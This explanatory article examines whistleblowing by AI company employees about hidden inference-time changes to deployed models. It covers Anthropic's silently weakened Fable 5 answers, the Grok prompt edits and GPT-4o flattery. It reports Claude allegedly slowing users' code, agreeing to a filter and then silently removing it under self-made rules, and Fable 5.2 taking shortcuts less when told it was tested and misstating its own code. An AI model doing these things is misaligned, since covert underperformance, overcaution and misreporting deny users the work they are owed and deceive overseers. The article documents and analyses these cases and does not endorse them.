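# Whistleblowing by AI company employees about undisclosed changes to deployed model behaviour

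## Published behaviour standards and the ways a deployed model can be changed

Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly publish documents describing how they want those models to behave. Customers use a larger system, which combines the model with a good deal of other software. A company can use that software to change the answers at any time, for all users or only some, without retraining the model or editing the published document. Most such changes are routine, and many protect people. Some could contradict what the company has told the public. Often only the company's employees would be in a position to know, and whistleblowing begins when one of them reports such a change.

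### What developers have published

A model spec is a developer's published statement of how it wants its models to behave. *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?*, a note from the research organisation Forethought, says that specs usually contain rules the model will follow, default behaviours, and guidance for weighing high-level aims against each other. OpenAI, which first published its Model Spec in 2024, writes it mainly for human readers, while Anthropic writes its equivalent, which it calls a constitution, mainly for the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude.

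Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, written for the research organisation GovAI, listed only these two companies as having published specs. Google DeepMind had earlier published rules for a research chatbot named Sparrow, but Chan found it unclear whether they still applied to the company's models. Microsoft AI published a 37-page draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reported that the code will guide the company's models from 2027. By November, developers "from around the world" had begun to publish such documents, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026).

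OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that it has reorganised the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous text and found that the "red-line" principles, which are commitments about OpenAI's own conduct, were unchanged and that the ranking of instructions was fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 wording is therefore still a usable guide to both. Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026. In late November, the version on the company's website, *Claude's Constitution*, still applied to mainline, general-access Claude models, and Anthropic still acknowledged in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

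A company can also have a spec without publishing it. According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, signatories of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to including a spec in the Model Reports for models that pose systemic risk. The specs go to the EU's AI Office.

None of these texts guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company usually aims the spec up to three months ahead, and that training can lag behind it, accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss unusual situations. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may fall short of its constitution, and commits to being open about where it does, for example in system cards. So an employee who notices only that a model behaves differently from its spec has weak evidence, because the cause may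 be an unintended training fault.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic issues a card with each model release and a risk report every three to six months, and is trying to publish more standalone reports, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). If the company changed a model's behaviour a week after release, the card would not include the change unless somebody amended it.

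A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing catastrophic risk, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It covers a much narrower range of behaviour than a spec. Chan gives the example of xAI, whose August 2025 framework described no measures against unauthorised edits to a system prompt, although such an edit had led its chatbot Grok to make antisemitic comments the month before.

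The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or a business customer places before a conversation. It often contains operational details, such as which tools the model may use. The model uses this text directly but may not have access to the spec while answering.

### The path of a request

Suppose a journalist asks a chatbot to list the weaknesses in a water company's accident report. The answer depends first on the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn input text into output text. If training had taught the model to criticise large companies less harshly, every user would get the milder answer, and correcting it would normally take more training.

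Any change made later in the path is an inference-time intervention, meaning that it takes effect while the model is answering. *Position* (2026), a paper on removing dangerous abilities from models, also distinguishes control through training data and the learning process from control by external guardrails at inference time, and recommends using them together as layers of defence.

The journalist's question reaches the model after a system prompt. OpenAI may insert its own system messages, and its *Model Spec* (2025) warns that outside developers who build on its models may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. Rules at this level can differ by product and by traits of the user, such as age. Businesses that build on Claude, which Anthropic calls operators, also write system prompts, and Askell and colleagues instruct Claude to assume that users may not be able to see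 them. Their example of a harmless instruction is an airline telling Claude not to discuss the weather, so that the airline doesn't seem to be forecasting delays. Hidden instructions are ordinary, and the companies openly acknowledge using them even where they keep the wording private.

A classifier, a separate program that sorts requests or answers, may also process the question. It might score the likelihood that the journalist is planning an attack on a water supply and compare the score with a threshold. The score doesn't change the answer by itself, but it can trigger a refusal, which the journalist would notice, or a less noticeable intervention. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, published in 2026, lists three less noticeable methods that Anthropic named that June in the system card for Claude Fable 5: prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

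In prompt modification, software adds to or rewrites the user's text before it reaches the model. The journalist's screen shows only the original question, but the model might also receive a request to keep the criticism brief. Milder changes to the input are common. For example, when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which part remains.

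A steering vector changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal calculations. Each layer of the model represents the text it is processing as a list of numbers, h, which it passes to the next layer. Engineers can collect these lists for two contrasting sets of answers, such as candid and evasive ones, and subtract the candid average from the evasive average. The difference is the steering vector, v. While the model is answering, the software replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. This makes the reply more evasive. Setting α to zero restores the original behaviour. Inspecting the prompt or the stored weights would not reveal the change.

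Parameter-efficient fine-tuning typically leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common form, a weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; an adapter of rank 8 needs 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. A server can apply the adapter to some requests and not others. A small adapter can have a large effect on behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic trained a single adapter that, when attached to models with deliberately implanted behaviours, made them describe those behaviours in plain language.

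Routing sends the request to a different model, perhaps a weaker or cheaper one. This is a visible fallback if the company tells the user. Otherwise, the user gets a reply under the usual product name and has no obvious way to tell that another model wrote it.

A hidden conditional intervention is an inference-time intervention that acts only on certain requests or users and that the company does not disclose to the users affected. Any of the quiet methods can be used this way. Which employees would come across one depends on how the company divides its work and on its access rules, which differ between firms. The middle column below is therefore an inference from the jobs each change requires.

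| Point of change | Staff likely to come across it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Research, data and evaluation teams; reviewers of the release | The same tendency in every conversation, perhaps with a note in the system card |
| System prompt | Product and policy staff who write it; engineers with access to its edit history | Usually nothing, unless the company publishes the prompt |
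| Classifier | The safeguards team that trains it and sets the threshold; reviewers of flagged traffic | Nothing from the sorting itself; a refusal or notice if the score triggers one |
| Prompt modification | Engineers who maintain the serving software; anyone able to read the final text sent to the model | Their own question, unaltered on the screen |
| Steering vector | A few specialists in model internals; whoever approves its use | A fluent answer, possibly worse or slanted |
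| Fine-tuned add-on | The team that trained it; engineers who load it onto servers | A fluent answer, possibly worse or slanted |
| Routing to another model | Infrastructure staff who watch traffic and costs | A notice if the fallback is visible; otherwise an ordinary-looking reply |

### A standard for the model and a change in the system

Forethought argues that a spec which sets a target only for training leaves every later step uncovered. A company can change the system's behaviour while keeping the same spec and the same weights. Under the constitution, Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about falling short. Before Anthropic reversed course, the Fable 5 safeguard silently weakened answers to certain requests, which plausibly conflicted with that standard. Similar mechanisms could make an honest model less honest on a sensitive question, or bias an impartial one towards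 a particular company or government.

Such a change would also be far easier to hide than a new training target. It can single out a demographic group, a political party or one person, and the company can introduce and withdraw it quickly. Forethought adds that once a company knows how to do this, governments might pressure it to alter answers for their own purposes, as they have pressured social media companies to promote or hide certain kinds of speech.

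All of this rests on one episode, which shows that a developer can build a hidden intervention into a commercial product but not how often this happens. The warning about governments is a forecast.

The companies' own statements mostly support the premise about specs. OpenAI writes that its Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and mentions memory, monitoring and policy enforcement among the other layers. Anthropic says it aims for its other guidance and training to agree with the constitution, a statement that doesn't mention filters or routing. Still, OpenAI has promised more than Forethought acknowledges. Its red-line principles commit it to transparency when it adapts model behaviour in significant ways in its own consumer products. Its March 2026 post also describes them as a commitment never to use system messages in those products to compromise objectivity on purpose.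 These promises are limited, because OpenAI only encourages businesses that build on its models to follow them, the promise about objectivity mentions only system messages, and "significant" is open to interpretation.

The word "model" is also ambiguous. Chan uses it interchangeably with "AI system", and on that reading a filter that makes answers dishonest breaches a spec that requires honesty. If an employee relies on this reading, the company will probably reply that "model" doesn't include the filter. A system spec, which Forethought proposes as one remedy, would remove the ambiguity by describing the whole deployed system, including prompts, filters and routing.

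Companies often have sound reasons for keeping these layers confidential. Chan notes that a list of monitoring metrics could help attackers undermine safety filters, and that alignment techniques have commercial value. Neither reason clearly justifies concealing that a certain kind of request gets an altered answer, since a company can disclose this without publishing the trigger. For some safeguards, though, even that disclosure might help someone probing their limits.

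### Why employees are the likeliest witnesses

A narrow intervention is almost impossible to detect from outside the company. The journalist has one answer and no unaltered copy of the model to compare it with, and language models usually vary their wording between attempts anyway. Chan observes that users might not recognise that a model has manipulated them.

Independent testers can detect broad changes more easily because they can ask the same questions many times, but they will usually miss targeted ones. If an intervention affects one account in 10,000, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen accounts has roughly a 10 per cent chance of including even one affected account (1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095), and the testers must still ask the right question and notice that the answer is worse. If the change is triggered by one person's identity, testers will almost certainly never trigger it. They also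 cannot detect a change by testing the model after the company has switched it off.

Inside the company, identifiable people make the same change through ordinary work. Somebody trained the classifier and chose its threshold, somebody computed the vector or the adapter, and in a well-run company somebody else reviewed the code and approved the release. A quick rollback ends the effect on users but often adds another entry to the record.

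Each of these people may know only part of what happened, though. The engineer who loads an adapter may not know its purpose, and the manager who approved it may wrongly believe that users get a notice. Chan suggests that developers state publicly whether and when employees can blow the whistle on egregious violations of a spec. Forethought also argues that, once a company has pledged not to use hidden interventions, reporting one would be as reasonable as reporting a breach of the spec.

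### Whistleblowing, leaking, resignation and dissent

Whistleblowing is when an insider reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. Suspicion is enough, so an insider who reports in good faith but turns out to be mistaken is still a whistleblower. For example, an engineer blows the whistle if they find that a chatbot quietly softens its answers about a water company and take the evidence to the board or to a regulator with power over the matter.

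Leaking is the unauthorised release of confidential material, usually to the press or the public and often anonymously. The material need not reveal any wrongdoing. For example, an engineer who posts the launch date of the next model is leaking but not whistleblowing. Leaking and whistleblowing overlap when an insider gives a journalist confidential evidence of serious misconduct, and countries treat that case differently.

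Resigning in protest may draw attention, but it passes on no information unless the engineer also tells someone what happened. It normally ends the engineer's access to the records.

Dissent over policy is disagreement with a decision whose facts are already public. If a company announces that it will send questions about water infrastructure to a weaker model, and tells users each time it does, an engineer who thinks this is overcautious is disputing the company's judgement, not exposing something it concealed. Policy dissent is harder to distinguish from a complaint about concealment when a company technically discloses a change where few people would look. Forethought argues that companies should disclose conditional interventions prominently, not in a previously unknown section of a model card.

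In law, retaliation is harm done to a worker because of a report, from dismissal to exclusion from meetings. A protected disclosure is a report that an employer may not legally punish someone for making. A report that counts as whistleblowing in the everyday sense may not be protected, depending on the country, who receives it and what the hidden change did.

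## Cases of undisclosed or barely disclosed changes, and who found them

Several times in 2025 and 2026, people outside xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic found, or believed they had found, that one of these companies had changed a model they were using. How much the company had told them beforehand varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case, and the only one here in which the developer confirmed building a safeguard to weaken answers without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, but where few users would look.

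### The Fable 5 safeguard

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners, but with extra safeguards. In the launch post, Anthropic listed three subjects that would trigger a classifier: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic would tell the user each time.

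A fourth subject appeared only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, noted that the launch post left it out. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Anthropic wrote that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Its three examples were software pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems for training across many machines, and the design of AI chips. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Instead, the company would weaken the answers. It introduced the three methods described earlier with "such as", so it is unclear which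 of them it used in the released product.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect roughly 30 per cent or more of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent far more than average, which would lower the share, but the safeguard could still interfere with their requests frequently.

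Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critical article by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, quotes Anthropic's stated reason in full. The company feared speeding up other developers, who might build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that danger was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A technical restriction would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

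This explains why Anthropic wanted to restrict the work, but not why it hid the restriction. The company explained that two days later, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. According to the company, an invisible one can be narrower, with very few false positives, so it could release the model sooner.

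The LessWrong essay describes an example of such probing, an automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute published. Software repeatedly rewrites a forbidden prompt and uses the classifier's decision on each version to guide the next. A notice that the classifier has flagged a request gives the attacker that decision, whereas a slightly worse answer gives very little information. The essay then raises the question of why Anthropic did not hide its safeguards for cyberattacks and biology, where misuse seems more dangerous. A partial answer may be that Anthropic had already been running classifiers for some time and could extend them to those subjects.

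The hidden safeguard was hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own constitution. The constitution treats one form of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) as dishonest: handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise. It also says Claude should tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't give the reason, so that they can seek help elsewhere. It is less clear whether Anthropic violated the constitution's wording, which sets a standard for the model but not clearly for the rest of the system. One commenter on the LessWrong essay argued that Claude would still be trying to help, just less effectively than it could. Even so, the user would receive the same weakened answer.

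A user of Hacker News, a technology forum, quoted the paragraph in a thread headed *System Card*, 52 minutes after another user had posted a link to the card. Willison wrote about it the next day and credited a blogger named Jonathon Ready with highlighting it.

Under the original policy, Fable 5 still handled the affected requests itself but gave deliberately weakened answers. The public learned of this from Anthropic's own document rather than from an experiment. Some later press accounts described the episode wrongly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said researchers noticed that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and Futurism also wrote that Anthropic had quietly moved users down to less powerful models.

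### Objections, reversal and the rewritten card

Critics objected that Anthropic was withholding its best model from AI research and that it was doing so secretly, often without separating the two complaints. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions of both kinds. Lambert called the covert withdrawal of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its strongest model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

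Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist, also criticised the restriction. He wrote that he had argued for eight months that this was coming, and that concentrating such abilities would slow scientific progress. He was the closest to an insider among the critics Goldman named, but he was criticising a policy that Anthropic had already published.

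Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and asked why it had not treated AI research the same way. He considered a model misaligned if it becomes less capable without notifying its user. He worried that a company might next have a model silently manipulate a workplace whose activities it considered unsafe, though he said Anthropic had not done this.

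Secrecy also removed a check on mistakes. Anthropic had previously used complaints about flagged innocent requests to improve its classifiers, but users couldn't report false positives they couldn't see. The LessWrong essay adds that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more subjects without anyone outside the company being sure of the cause. Its author asked friends in AI safety research whether their own work would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. So many more people had reason to distrust an odd answer than actually received a weakened one.

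Two commenters disagreed about how well the secrecy would have worked against determined rivals, though neither offered a test. One expected Chinese developers to work out the pattern within hours and treat weakened answers as refusals. The other doubted this, because a developer who had never seen Fable 5's full ability would have nothing to compare the answers with.

By 11 June, Anthropic had announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It told reporters "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Starting that week, flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, and businesses using Claude through its programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal. The company warned that users might see more false positives. Soon afterwards, a commenter on the LessWrong essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine-learning paper.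 The answer was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

Anthropic also rewrote the card. In the 11 June changelog of its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that a previous version described different safeguards, and lists the altered passages. In the new section 1.5, it explains that its apps switch models automatically and notify the user, while the API blocks the request by default. That section no longer includes the original paragraph, the list of methods or the 0.03 per cent estimate. The cover is still dated 9 June, so anyone citing the card needs to specify the version.

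Anthropic kept a passage on the possible welfare of its models that describes some of the work before launch. Early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with signs of apparent distress, which the launched version did not increase. Staff also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by launch. So before the public knew about the safeguard, Anthropic had prototypes, test results and written explanations of it, and staff who had worked with them.

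Commenters could only guess why Anthropic disclosed the safeguard when it could have left it out of the card. One suggested that complete secrecy would have alienated some of the company's researchers, and that a whistleblower's account would have hurt its reputation ten times more than an admission. Another thought Anthropic wanted to encourage other developers to do the same. If the first is right, the possibility that an employee would report the safeguard influenced the company, even though nobody did. Whether an employee should have reported it is a separate question, which depends partly on how far a paragraph in a 319-page document counts as disclosure.

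### The sabotage claims of November 2026

Anthropic took a different approach with Claude Fable 5.2, announcing in its launch post of 9 November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), that it had limited certain AI research skills during training. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes the passage. The affected skills include improving the architecture of language models and optimising kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips. In these areas Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic added that it had protected related abilities, such as ordinary machine-learning research, and did not alter them at inference time. A small set of topics still triggers a visible fallback to Opus 5.

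In a post on 24 November, the AI developer Pietro Schirano accused Claude models of trying to sabotage research "at every stage". The post drew nearly three million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026). Schirano had written an add-on named "DoNotSabotage" to send such work to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. He had once worked for Anthropic as a contract engineer, according to his LinkedIn profile, but he based the accusation on his experience as a user and cited no inside knowledge.

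Three days later, a developer known as Astropulse published a comparison of two image models trained on his own work. He had built one with Claude and trained it for 24,000 steps, and built the other with Google's Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. He then had Gemini Neon audit his other projects. According to the audit, Claude had made "active decisions" to slow his tools. He found that removing Claude's changes made them run 1.6 times faster.

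*One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports a complaint from Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company and wanted features that used race and estimated IQ. By his account, Claude appeared to agree to a racial filter, then removed it under a rule it had made for itself and didn't report the removal.

Edwin Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, first replied to Schirano that the company doesn't degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". In a longer post on 27 November, he wrote that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". He thought some of the reports reflected "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it sets for itself during long tasks. Users can ask it to review and remove those rules, and Anthropic is trying to reduce the problem in future models. Arbus also called June's hidden limits a mistake and noted that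 some people were circulating screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 card. According to *Claude als Saboteur?* (Cornelißen, 2026), Anthropic had still made no formal statement by 28 November, although Arbus had used "we".

The public evidence doesn't establish deliberate sabotage. Astropulse's comparison covered one project, and differences between the two agents' technical choices could produce a large gap without any intent. The faster code is more concrete evidence, but clumsy programming would also explain it. Another AI model can flag suspicious lines, which a person then has to check, but it can't determine why they are there. Claude's admission of mistakes to Schirano doesn't help establish sabotage either, because, as Breunig points out, models will usually apologise under pressure even for good decisions.

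Breunig found no full logs or repeatable experiments among the claims. He suggests instead that current models make many decisions without asking because developers train them to work independently. In his own experiments, a passing remark led Claude to change several variables before the next run without telling him. He saw similar behaviour in GPT and GLM models, and even in models with their guardrails removed. Instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed it. If competitors' models do the same, a secret policy at Anthropic is unlikely to be the main cause.

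Still, outsiders can't fully verify Anthropic's account either. The company attributes only "some reports" to overcaution, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the training limits spread to nearby skills that it says it protected. Breunig cites a benchmark on which Fable 5.2 does worse at AI development than GLM-5.3. That result fits the announced limits but doesn't show how far they extend. If Kozloski's log is accurate, Claude wasn't open about what it had left out, which would fall short of the constitution even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. Full logs and repeated trials could help resolve these questions, and Anthropic's internal training records could resolve more of them.

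The June episode made the November claims easier to believe. Earlier in 2026, Goldman had reported complaints from developers about changes that Anthropic quietly made to Claude Code, its programming tool, which they said made it worse. Once a company has hidden one intervention, users can reasonably suspect another, but they can't tell from suspicion alone whether the cause is a secret policy or a fault.

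### Three changes to Grok's instructions

In the three Grok cases, xAI explained the changes only after users had noticed their effects. In February 2025, users who inspected the chatbot's system prompt found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or US President Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without asking anyone, and that xAI had reversed it once users pointed it out. He added that the company deliberately left its prompts open to view.

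The change on 14 May was much more conspicuous, as Grok's account on X began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt without authorisation early on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process and violated its internal policies, but it did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

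On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Chan treats this as the result of an unauthorised prompt change, but in its apology four days later, xAI blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot, which had added outdated instructions to Grok's input for about 16 hours. The instructions were to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI stressed that the language model itself was not the cause. By the time it apologised, the company had removed a line from its published prompt that encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them.

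So although xAI had begun publishing Grok's main prompt in May, the public could not be sure of seeing every instruction Grok received. Who was responsible also depends on which of the two explanations is true. A lone employee who evades review has broken the company's rules, whereas an approved update that revives old instructions points to a weakness in the company's testing. Outsiders must rely on xAI's account of which happened on each occasion.

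### Model switching and flattery at OpenAI

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some sensitive ChatGPT conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The change still surprised users who had selected GPT-4o, an older model that many of them were fond of. Later that month, they noticed that some replies read differently and complained that OpenAI was switching models without telling them.

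Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 27 September that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which could switch models for a single message when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. ChatGPT would identify the active model if the user asked. The company had a serious reason for the change, since a poor answer to someone in distress can do great harm. The case falls between a hidden switch and a visible fallback, because OpenAI had described the plan in public, but a user who missed the announcement and didn't think to ask would not have known.

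An earlier OpenAI case involved training rather than routing. In late April 2025, the company released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the release note described it only as an improvement. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad or dangerous ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. The company's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, and nobody has produced evidence that the company intended the result. Chan cites OpenAI's later account as an example of useful reporting by a developer.

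According to that account, some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its other evaluations looked good and users in a trial had liked it. The company later acknowledged that this was the wrong decision. The testers had raised their concern through a normal review, a less formal step than whistleblowing, and the public heard of it only after users had complained.

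### Who noticed first

No public record shows that an employee's report revealed any of these changes. Users found most of them by noticing strange answers or reading a prompt, and readers of Anthropic's card found the Fable 5 safeguard. Employees may have objected privately, and a company might fix a problem without disclosing it.

These cases are also a biased sample, because each left something for outsiders to notice. Grok's political remarks appeared in public posts, outsiders could inspect the February prompt, and Anthropic published its own description. A change that affected only a few accounts, produced plausible answers and appeared in no document would probably be missing from the table below. The short correction times reflect the same bias, since they come from cases that attracted attention quickly.

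| Case | What changed | Published standard it touched | Who noticed | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt told it to ignore certain criticism of Musk and Trump | No published spec; conflicted with xAI's stated aim of seeking truth | Users who read the prompt | Soon after users publicised it; total duration unclear |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | A training update made it flatter users | Model Spec's guidance against flattery | Users; some testers had felt uneasy before release | Withdrawal began three days after full release |
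| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt dictated a response on a political topic | No published spec; xAI cited its internal policies | Users on X | About a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | A code update added outdated instructions | No published spec | Users on X; xAI says it also saw the posts that morning | About 16 hours |
| ChatGPT, September 2025 | A router sent some sensitive messages to another model | OpenAI's promise of transparency about significant changes, as worded in October 2025 | Users of GPT-4o | OpenAI explained the routing within days and kept it |
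| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Hidden safeguard weakened answers on frontier AI development | The constitution's rule against passing off watered-down work | Readers of the system card | About two days |
| Claude, November 2026 | Alleged sabotage, unproven; Anthropic had announced limits on some research skills | The constitution's honesty standard, if the claims are true | Users comparing results and code | No confirmed sabotage to correct; Anthropic is working on "overcaution" |

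## Establishing what was changed and keeping evidence

In the water company example, an engineer might notice that a server loads an adapter for some requests and not others. The adapter could be meant to soften criticism of the company, but it could also be an unfinished experiment or a fix for an unrelated fault. Records the engineer already uses at work will often narrow this down. Employees do not need a complete answer before getting advice, and they should not search systems outside their job to find one.

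### Six questions, in order

An insider would normally see a change in behaviour in tests that the company repeats before and after each release, in refusal rates, or in a cluster of customer complaints. But a faulty measurement can look like such a change. When Claude Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026 after a period offline, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton explained in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* (2026) that only three of the twelve tasks had reached the model. A new classifier had sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark scored each of them as zero.

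A model can also respond differently to different kinds of request without any switch in the surrounding software. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1 barely changed. Peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, an engineer who finds that two kinds of request get different treatment should check whether the server handled them differently. If the prompt, adapter and routing were the same for both, the cause is probably in the model's training.

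The next step is to establish whether anyone intended the change. Design documents, code reviews and the stated goal of an adapter's training are good evidence, and so is a condition in the code that names a subject or a customer. The size of the effect is poor evidence, because bugs can have large effects too. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. A staged rollout, in which a company gives a new version to a few users first, can look like targeting, but it normally picks users at random and widens on a schedule. An overcautious model, which was Anthropic's explanation for some of the November 2026 complaints, would leave no matching change in the serving software.

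The third kind of evidence is approval records, which include the names on a code change, the minutes of a launch review, and the ticket that requested the work. They may show that one person acted alone, as xAI said happened with Grok's prompt in May 2025, or that a manager approved something different from what engineers built. An employee who can't find an approval can't conclude that there was none, because the change may have been discussed somewhere they have no access to.

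To find out whom the change affects, the employee needs to know what triggers it and how often it fires, neither of which requires opening anyone's conversations. The change may turn out to apply only to staff test accounts, or to be in the code but switched off. A low count is not reassuring by itself. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov objected that Anthropic's estimate of 0.03 per cent of traffic measured how often the Fable 5 safeguard fired, not how often it fired on the wrong person. Only Anthropic could check the figure, since it had built the classifier and had not published its definition of the forbidden work. Somebody on the safeguards team might know the false positive rate, which no customer could calculate.

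An employee should check whether the change was disclosed, because disclosures are easy to overlook. Chauvin and colleagues detected changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends requests. One of the eight changes matched an entry in the public changelog of the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. A customer who didn't read the changelog would have thought the switch was secret. The employee should look in the launch post, the system card and its revisions, the help pages, the developer documentation and the terms of service. They can also ask the product team where users learn about the feature, which is an ordinary question in most companies.

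Finally, the employee should write down the exact published sentence that the change appears to contradict, with the document's date and version. This often weakens a seemingly strong case, because the sentence may describe an aim, allow an exception or, like OpenAI's promise about objectivity, cover only part of the system. If the change contradicts no published sentence, it may still be harmful or illegal, but the complaint is not about a broken promise.

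### Why a model's confession proves little

Asking the model whether it is holding back is the quickest test, but the answer is almost worthless as evidence. A language model produces its answer from the text it receives, which normally includes nothing about the router that chose the model or the classifier that scored the question. A steering vector leaves no trace in that text either. One commenter on the LessWrong essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had a debugging question diverted to Opus 4.8 as a supposed cybersecurity risk. When the commenter described this in a new conversation, Fable apologised for the false flag, even though a separate program had made the decision in a conversation Fable had no access to.

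Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested self-reports by asking each of several open models about its identity 500 times. The models could name their family and developer, but they answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time when asked about size or quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits to save money). When the researchers used a system prompt to tell other companies' models that they were Meta's LLaMA, many gave the wrong name.

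Models can also misreport their own work. In the tests by peralice, Fable 5.2 described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference was material. The LessWrong essay ends with Fable's reflections on its own safeguard, but warns that the model had searched the web first and had probably absorbed opinions from the articles it found. A model's confession can lead an investigator to a line of code or a log entry, which then serves as the evidence.

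### How many requests an outsider needs

The earlier calculation for randomly chosen accounts also works for requests. If a hidden change affects a share p of requests and a tester sends n at random, the chance of hitting at least one affected request is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5 puts p at 0.0003, so a tester would need about 10,000 requests (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9997) for a 95 per cent chance.

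That figure is optimistic, because Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect a small number of organisations, and a tester asking general questions might never resemble them. A tester who sends an affected request gets one slightly worse, unmarked answer among 10,000. Averages don't help either, because if the success rate on affected requests falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the overall rate falls by only 0.006 of a percentage point.

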